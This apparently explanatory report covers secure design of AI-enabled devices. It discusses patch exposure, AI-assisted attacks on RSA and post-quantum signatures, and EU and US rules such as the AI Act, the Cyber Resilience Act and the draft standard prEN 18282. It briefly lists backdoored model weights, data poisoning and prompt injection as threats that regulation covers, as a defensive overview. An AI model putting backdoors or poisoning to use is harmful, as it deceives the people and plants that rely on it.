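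The typical project had about six people and lasted two months, and only two projects were embedded systems. All of them followed a development method from the institute that employed two of the paper's authors, and that method emphasises early reviews. Most importantly, the data stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues point out that the older studies reported steep increases well before delivery, which should have appeared in the newer data too. The study is therefore a fair test of Boehm's curve, but it does not measure the cost of a recall.

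Evidence on the cost of fixing defects after delivery is limited. Menzies and colleagues report that workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM put this cost in large projects at 137 and 117 times the cost of fixing defects early, but the participants did not provide the raw data.

For a physical device, most of the extra cost may come from replacing hardware rather than from programming. Suppose a maker could add a security chip to 10,000 controllers during design for $4 each, or $40,000 in total. Replacing the circuit boards later would cost $200 each, including a technician's visit, or $2 million in total. The late fix would cost 50 times as much even if engineers needed no extra time to design it.

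The maker pays the $2 million only if the need arises, so that ratio alone doesn't justify buying the chip. If the chance of needing the replacement is 2%, the expected cost of waiting is $40,000, the same as the chip. Above 2%, the chip is the better choice, and the threshold is lower once the maker counts the harm from attacks before the replacement. A maker can't afford every defence that might be useful, so it has to compare them this way, usually with very uncertain probabilities.

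Recertification adds a cost to each release. If an assessor charges $50,000 to review any change to a safety function, ten fixes cost $500,000 to release separately and $50,000 to release together. The maker therefore has a strong reason to hold fixes for a combined release, which leaves customers exposed in the meantime.

### Technical debt in AI systems

Shortcuts in design, code or documentation create extra work later, which software engineers call "technical debt". This debt builds up slowly as a product grows. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and identifies 31 types of debt, grouped into seven classes by cause, such as data and libraries, architecture, and testing. It links the debts to six safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities, and collects 34 guidelines, 26 of them about security.

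One type is "undeclared consumers", meaning systems that use a model's output without its developers knowing. At the bottling plant, the purchasing department might use the crack probabilities to rate its glass suppliers. If engineers retrain the model to resist altered images, the probabilities may shift. The engineers would adjust the mechanical arm's threshold, but the supplier ratings would become inaccurate and nobody would know why.

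Tukur and colleagues argue that such debts often stay hidden, and that feedback loops and changing data make their causes hard to trace. In a feedback loop, a model's output affects the data that later trains it. For instance, a model that predicts pump failures may learn from records of repairs it recommended. If an attacker falsifies some readings, the resulting repairs enter the records and can influence the next version of the model even after the utility has removed the false readings.

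A count of debt types doesn't show how common each one is or how much work it takes to fix. The examples suggest that replacing a model late can be harder than replacing a library, because fewer people know what depends on the model's exact behaviour. Some of the guidelines are also easier to apply to a finished product than others. A maker can add monitoring for unusual behaviour through an update, but switching from AI to human control works only if the product has controls that a person can use.

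### How long devices stay exposed

Suppose researchers disclose a flaw in a fleet of 10,000 devices, and a patch is ready the same day. Owners install it on 9,000 devices at an even rate over 30 days, so these are exposed for 15 days on average:

9,000 × 15 = 135,000 device-days

The other 1,000 never receive it, perhaps because they have no network connection or their owners have forgotten them. Over a year, they add

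1,000 × 365 = 365,000 device-days

The forgotten devices, one tenth of the fleet, therefore account for 73% of the exposure. Patching the other 9,000 twice as fast would cut exposure by 67,500 device-days. Reaching half of the forgotten devices on day 30 would cut it by 167,500, so the maker might do better to track down owners than to speed up downloads.

That conclusion changes if attackers move quickly. On day 1, 9,700 devices are unpatched, and an automated attack could hit all of them before most owners have read the warning. By day 30, only 1,000 are. The total number of device-days is a good measure of risk if attacks are spread over the year, but not if most come in the first few days.

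Each day of waiting for a patch also adds 10,000 device-days of exposure. If the maker releases certified updates every 90 days, a fix waits 45 days on average, which adds 450,000 device-days, nearly as much as all other exposure that year. The SGLang flaws that CERT/CC published in July 2026 had no patches, so users could only restrict access to the server or stop using it.

Attackers have exploited flaws in AI software, including LMDeploy and LiteLLM. But two cases are too few to establish a typical delay before exploitation, and CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities records when the agency listed a flaw, which may be well after the first attack.

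AI is likely to shorten the delay. Attackers can compare the code before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed, and language models can do much of that work. AI can also speed up the rest of an attack, as it did in Monterrey. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). This warning is a forecast, and it comes partly from companies that sell AI.

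### When the signature itself becomes weak

Secure boot and signed updates work only if nobody but the maker can produce a valid signature. Many devices rely on RSA, whose security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its prime factors.

A toy version shows why factoring matters. Let the secret primes be 3 and 11. The public key is their product, 33, together with the number 3. The private key is 7. To sign the fingerprint 4, the maker calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The device checks this signature by calculating 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the fingerprint.

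Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can find the private key. It is the number that, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Since 3 × 7 = 21, the private key is 7. Real keys use products that are hundreds of digits long.

Factoring has become easier with AI's help. In September 2026, Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing software for graphics processors (GPUs) and factored an 896-bit number, 16 days after the previous record. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies about 1,100 GPUs running at once. However, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that ordinary computers still cannot factor 2048-bit keys.

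In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents found more efficient ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). One forgery takes about four billion queries, according to *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026). If each query is a request to the system that holds the private key, a small controller that answers ten a second would need almost 13 years to answer them all. The private key that a maker uses to sign updates is normally not on the device. Factoring is the greater danger to old devices, because it requires only the public key, which an attacker can read from any device or update.

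On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods used on the internet. The weaknesses are in the methods themselves, so correcting the code won't remove them. The companies did not name the algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. They are moving their own systems to "post-quantum" algorithms, designed to resist quantum computers, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. The new US standards for these algorithms use different mathematics and do not have the same weaknesses.

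Outsiders disagree about how worried to be. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves (another common method) is affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Keenan Skelly of Divergent Labs responded to the alarm by saying "Nobody broke RSA" (quoted in gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Both could be right, since a method can become weaker long before anyone breaks it in practice. The maker of a controller with a 15-year life has to plan for all 15 years.

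### Devices with fixed keys

A web company can switch algorithms by changing its software and certificates, but even this is slow. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out that some steps must follow others, since an organisation can't issue new certificates until it has set up the authority that signs them. As of September 2026, only 16 implementations of post-quantum algorithms had the certification that US government buyers require.

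A device with a key fingerprint in its fuses and an RSA check in read-only memory is much harder to change. If an attacker learns to forge the maker's signature, the device will accept the attacker's software, including a malicious model, as a genuine update. The maker can't replace the first check with a patch, and although it can turn off remote updates, it then can't fix anything else remotely. The NSA therefore advises buyers of national security systems to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the fixed parts that start the chain of checks), and to plan for replacing equipment where necessary.

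Choosing a stronger algorithm isn't enough, because the replacement may also weaken. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. Claude took about 60 hours to find the attack, and no production system used HAWK, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. A few days before the December announcement, Anthropic published work that weakens the mathematics behind two of the finished standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. This work is not a practical break, and Anthropic says it is unrelated to the weaknesses the company announced with OpenAI. However, Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over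 the long run.

According to Otto, the NSA advises that being able to replace cryptography is no less important than its strength. Specialists call this crypto-agility, and the hardware has to support it too. A 2048-bit RSA signature takes up 256 bytes, but the smallest version of ML-DSA needs 2,420, so a bootloader that sets aside only 256 bytes can't fit the new signature. A designer can leave more space, store fingerprints of several keys in the fuses, and provide a way to disable a key later. The device can also require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both.

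### The case for relying on updates

If nobody can predict which attack will matter in five years, a maker may get more from fast updates than from trying to anticipate every threat. The A6000 graphics card looked fairly safe from Rowhammer in 2025 and much less so a year later. Many industrial controllers in use today predate prompt injection. Money spent defending against the wrong threat also leaves less for responding to real attacks.

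AI may also make repairs cheaper. The companies behind the August letter wrote that AI is "already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at attacking cryptography, because the world is already choosing new algorithms. His point supports early testing as much as late repair, because a flaw in HAWK is cheap to fix while HAWK is a candidate but would be very expensive to fix once it was in the read-only memory of a million devices.

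The argument for updates is strongest for ordinary code and weaker where most of the expense comes after the code is finished, in testing, certification and visits to the machine. AI also hasn't cleared the backlog of unpatched flaws that Anthropic found in its searches.

Fast updates also depend on decisions the maker takes before release. The device needs a way to receive updates, a trustworthy first step at start-up, spare storage, replaceable keys and a safety function that keeps working while the model changes. This list is much shorter than a list of every possible attack, and the maker can write it without knowing what the attacks will be.

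An update channel also gives attackers another way in, so some parts may be safer without one. A chlorine limiter that engineers have fully verified may never need a remote update. The inference server beside it depends on dozens of outside libraries and will need updates for as long as the plant uses it.

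## Laws and standards that require security from the design stage

Spare storage, replaceable keys and secure boot cost a maker money before it has sold any devices, and buyers can rarely tell whether a product has them. A maker that leaves them out can undercut a more careful competitor. The law can remove that advantage by requiring every seller in a market to do the same work. The European Union (EU) has gone furthest, with two laws that overlap when a product contains AI, but most of their security requirements don't apply until December 2027 or later.

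| From | Rule | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | US security requirements for new connected medical devices | Device makers |
| July 2024 | UN Regulation 155, for all new cars in the EU | Carmakers |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents | Makers of digital products sold in the EU |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act, Article 15, for listed uses such as critical infrastructure | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
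| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act, Article 15, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Providers of high-risk AI systems |

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the act, such as hiring or keeping a water supply safe. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside assessment under the product laws in Annex I.

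Article 15 requires providers to design these systems for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The system has to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider also needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

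- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with a pre-trained component used in training
- adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting the training data or the model
- model flaws

The article sets no success rate for these defences, so a provider can't tell from the law alone how many altered images a model may misread.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. For some uses, including AI in critical infrastructure, the duties now begin in December 2027, as the National Law Review confirms.

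The amendment also clarifies that a system used only for convenience, performance optimisation or the non-safety side of quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. At the water utility, a model that only forecasts pump repairs is probably not a safety component, but the model that sets the chlorine dose probably is, because a wrong dose could make people ill. This holds even if the utility bought the model to save chlorine. A provider might argue that the separate limiter makes the model's failures harmless. If a regulator accepted this, Article 15 would no longer cover the model, and the public's safety would depend on the limiter.

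Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a type before the start date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting Article 15. A medical device that reaches the market in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years. The exemption ends only if the design changes significantly, which gives makers a reason to avoid redesigning an old product, even to make it more secure. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

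Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and machinery. The amendment moved machinery, which includes many industrial robots, into this group. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, with or without AI. The Act sets requirements for "the design, development and production" of these products, according to its first article, reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*.

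From December 2027, a maker has to assess a product's security risks and act on the results at every stage from planning to maintenance. The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, and must have secure default settings and a limited attack surface. The maker also has to keep a bill of materials, but it only has to list top-level dependencies. A robot maker that uses vLLM could therefore list vLLM and leave out the image decoder two libraries further down, where the overflow was.

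Makers must provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. The support period must also reflect how long customers can reasonably expect to use the product, so five years would be hard to justify for a controller that normally runs for 15. In the act's explanatory recitals, the European Union asks makers to deliver security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. A factory could then patch its inference server without having to retest a new model. Automatic updates are not required in industrial settings where they could interfere with operations.

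The reporting duty is already in force, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product or a severe security incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) adds that a final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within one month for an incident. The duty also covers products sold before the law applied, which the design rules do not cover.

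Brombach (2026), in *CRA Reporting*, quotes the legal test for active exploitation, which is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused the flaw without the system owner's permission. He describes the resulting report as public, but the legal article he quotes requires notice only to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Such evidence will often be hard to find for attacks on a model, because an attack can look like an ordinary wrong diagnosis, in which case the 24-hour reporting deadline is not triggered.

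### Products that fall under both laws

A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. This rule appeared only in the Cyber Resilience Act until the 2026 amendment also added it to the AI Act.

A company that sells a chlorine-dosing unit containing an AI model has to cover data poisoning and adversarial attacks in its risk assessment, along with ordinary flaws such as an outdated library. It then normally follows the AI Act's assessment procedure, which for critical infrastructure is an internal check by the company. If the unit also belongs to one of the Cyber Resilience Act's categories of "important" or "critical" products, that act's procedure applies to the security part instead, so that classifying the unit as AI can't lead to a weaker check. The company signs a declaration of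 conformity, and its security work counts towards Article 15 of the AI Act only as far as that declaration covers it. The company still has to meet the separate requirements for accuracy and robustness.

Several AI components fall under only one of the two laws, or neither. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and cars, which have their own security rules. It covers products on the market, so a dosing model that a utility builds for itself falls under the AI Act but not the Cyber Resilience Act. The Cyber Resilience Act also covers cloud services that a product needs to work, such as storage for a connected camera's recordings. It generally doesn't cover a pump-forecasting service sold without a product, even though the vendor's connection could give an attacker a way into the plant.

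### What the draft standard leaves out

Both laws use words like "appropriate", so the practical detail comes from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a maker that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

The draft standard for Article 15's security requirements is prEN 18282. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), says the draft covers security specific to AI systems, "not conventional cybersecurity". The draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), states that conventional cybersecurity requirements still apply but are "outside the scope of this document".

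| Weakness | Within the draft's scope? | Main EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Yes | AI Act, Article 15 |
| Backdoor in a downloaded model's weights | Yes | AI Act, Article 15 |
| Program hidden in a downloaded pickle file | Probably not | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Overflow in an image decoder | No | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Flat, unprotected network at a utility | No | NIS2, the EU's security directive for operators of essential services |

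If an attacker put a backdoor and a hidden program in the same file, the maker would need two sets of rules to deal with them. A good argument for this split is that standards for conventional security already exist, and a second version for AI could contradict them. The danger is that a provider assumes prEN 18282 covers all of Article 15 and runs a carefully tested model on an unpatched server, even though the article has no exception for ordinary flaws.

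For each of the five problems in Article 15, the draft sets out measures for all five tasks, from prevention to control. It requires tests for poisoning and adversarial examples, with assumptions about what the attacker knows and acceptance criteria for the results. The contents list of the CEN-CENELEC draft shows about 11 pages on these measures and about one on threats specific to generative models, the natural place for prompt injection. A provider may replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if it documents the reason. That flexibility makes sense for a field without dependable defences, but a provider could use it to avoid an expensive test.

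The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and the German consultation ran until 15 July, according to DIN. In November, DIN's project page still listed only the May version. The draft's catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, which leaves little time to deal with the comments. Even if the standards bodies meet that date, the Commission must still cite the standard, and providers in critical infrastructure would have less than 11 months to apply it.

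Other standards are further ahead. The Commission has cited EN 18286, on quality management for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November 2026. It covers general security principles from design to decommissioning, and more than 30 standards are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

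### ETSI's baseline for AI security

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has a separate, voluntary standard for AI security, EN 304 223. It was developed from a British government code of practice and contains 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. Unlike prEN 18282, it covers the infrastructure around the model as well as attacks on the model.

Some of the standard's provisions match measures that have proved useful elsewhere. Developers should publish fingerprints of model components so that users can check them, and should repeat security tests after a major update as they would for a new model. Operators need a recovery plan that can restore the system to a known good state, which is the most dependable remedy for a backdoor. The standard also specifies who must carry out each provision, usually the developer or the system operator. A company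 can write these provisions into a purchase contract without waiting for prEN 18282, but following them does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

ETSI is also preparing standards for the Cyber Resilience Act. It put 17 drafts forward for approval in August 2026, according to *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026).

### Cars and medical devices

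UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for selling a car in the EU and many other countries. An authority first checks the carmaker's system for managing security during development, production and use, and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. It then checks each vehicle type, for which the carmaker must show that it identified the risks, including those from suppliers, dealt with them and tested its protections. The carmaker must also monitor attacks on cars already on the road.

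The regulation lets carmakers choose their method, and many use the international standard ISO/SAE 21434. The standard's method resembles the threat modelling for the chlorine plant, but engineers also rate how feasible each attack route is and how bad the outcome would be. Neither document prescribes tests for a learned model, so each carmaker has to decide whether to test a car by driving it past stickers and posters that imitate road signs.

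In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers new medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Makers must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, show that they have processes for keeping the device secure, and provide patches and a software bill of materials. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks this information. The statute does not mention attacks on models, and the FDA's recommendations about them are not binding in the way the statute is.

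### The 2026 US executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, sets deadlines of 30 and 60 days, the last of which fell at the beginning of August. The order places duties on government agencies but does not require robot makers or water companies to do anything.

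Within 30 days, CISA had to issue directives and guidance for defending civilian federal systems. It also had to make security tools easier to obtain for operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals and local utilities. The Treasury, with other agencies, had to set up a voluntary clearinghouse for companies to coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities, confirm the findings and help distribute patches. The clearinghouse could help clear the backlog of unpatched flaws.

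Trump's executive order required agencies to create, within 60 days, a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. A developer in the scheme can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* interprets the order as governing AI through cybersecurity and related policies instead of a regulatory regime for AI. Designers of AI components therefore get better access to help but no new design requirements.

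### Who should be responsible?

At a water plant, one company may train the model, a second company, the integrator, may build it into a dosing system, and the utility operates that system. Under the AI Act, the provider has most of the duties, and the integrator is probably the provider here. It can add a limiter but cannot inspect the training data, which it has never seen. The 2023 NCSC guidelines would place more of the responsibility on suppliers further up the chain.

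To close this gap, the AI Act requires a company that supplies a model or tool for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information, access and help it will give. Since the 2026 amendment, failing to do so can lead to a fine. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. If a customer turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation and disclose known failures, unless it clearly stated beforehand that nobody may use the system that way. Many providers will probably add such a statement to their terms.

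Some experts favour putting more responsibility on model developers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. After each round, the experts could read each other's reasons and change their answers. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the public most vulnerable. The researchers warn that this mismatch weakens the incentive to act.

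The experts rated 24 broad risks, including false information and the concentration of power, so their answers are of little help in deciding who should secure a dosing pump, where many dangerous mistakes come from the wiring and permissions around the model. A more useful rule is to give each duty to the party that can carry it out. The model's developer can control the training data, the integrator can separate the limiter, and only the utility can keep the controller off the public internet. One party still has to check that the pieces fit together, and the integrator is usually best placed to do so.

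### Open-source developers

When the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, open-source groups feared that volunteers would become liable for code they gave away. Legislators responded by exempting free software that its developers do not sell or otherwise use commercially. Foundations that support such software have lighter duties and face no fines under the act.

The manufacturer that builds the code into a product must check that code, and if it finds a flaw, it must fix its product and tell the maintainer. Under the full act, a company whose robot contains SGLang could not just wait for the maintainers to fix the unsafe use of pickle. It would have to repair the code, remove the feature or protect users another way. This seems fair, since the company earns money from the robot, but maintainers may still get many more questions and reports from manufacturers than they can answer.

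### Paperwork, late standards and factory equipment

Critics also complain that companies will produce documents without making their products safer. Most products under the Cyber Resilience Act, and most high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act, need no outside assessor. In its 2026 amendment, the European Union acknowledges that the compliance burden is "heavier than expected", partly because standards were late.

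The reporting deadlines can lead manufacturers to do technical work as well as paperwork. Doc McConnell of Finite State, a former CISA official, argues in The IT Nerd's *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU’s new vulnerability reporting mandates* (2026) that the main obstacle is "visibility", because many companies lack accurate lists of the software in their products. His company sells help with this, but a 24-hour deadline is hard to meet without such a list. The possible fines also give managers a reason to pay for one. Breaking the act's main requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

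Makers of industrial equipment raised a different concern in CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), which was that authorities would interpret overlapping security requirements inconsistently. They also did not expect the relevant standards before late 2026, while the Machinery Regulation was due to apply from January 2027. The recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act partly address these concerns by letting makers use the same security work for both laws, but each maker has to demonstrate the overlap and complete both assessments. The December 2025 guidance on operational technology acknowledges that AI standards mainly address office IT, but the exception for automatic updates in factories shows that legislators also considered industrial settings.

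Few people outside the standards committees can judge whether the new standards will suit factories. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised the issue with the Commission on 27 November. DIN charges at least €149.80 for the prEN 18282 draft, which may discourage a volunteer or a small utility, though not a carmaker.

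### Have such rules changed anything?

Regulation 155 has had the clearest effects so far. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car did not meet the regulation, and Volkswagen dropped its small Up because it judged that new electronics for the car would cost too much. Both were old designs near the end of production, so the regulation may only have ended their sales sooner. The cases still support the argument for building in security early, since two large companies chose to give up sales rather than add it to a finished car.

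They do not show that attackers now succeed less often against cars. Showing that would require comparing similar vehicles built before and after the regulation, but newer cars also have more software and more connections. There is even less to measure for AI components, because Article 15 does not yet apply. The reports that makers have had to file since September 2026 could eventually show which products attackers exploit and how quickly makers respond. At first, most of the reported flaws will probably be conventional ones.
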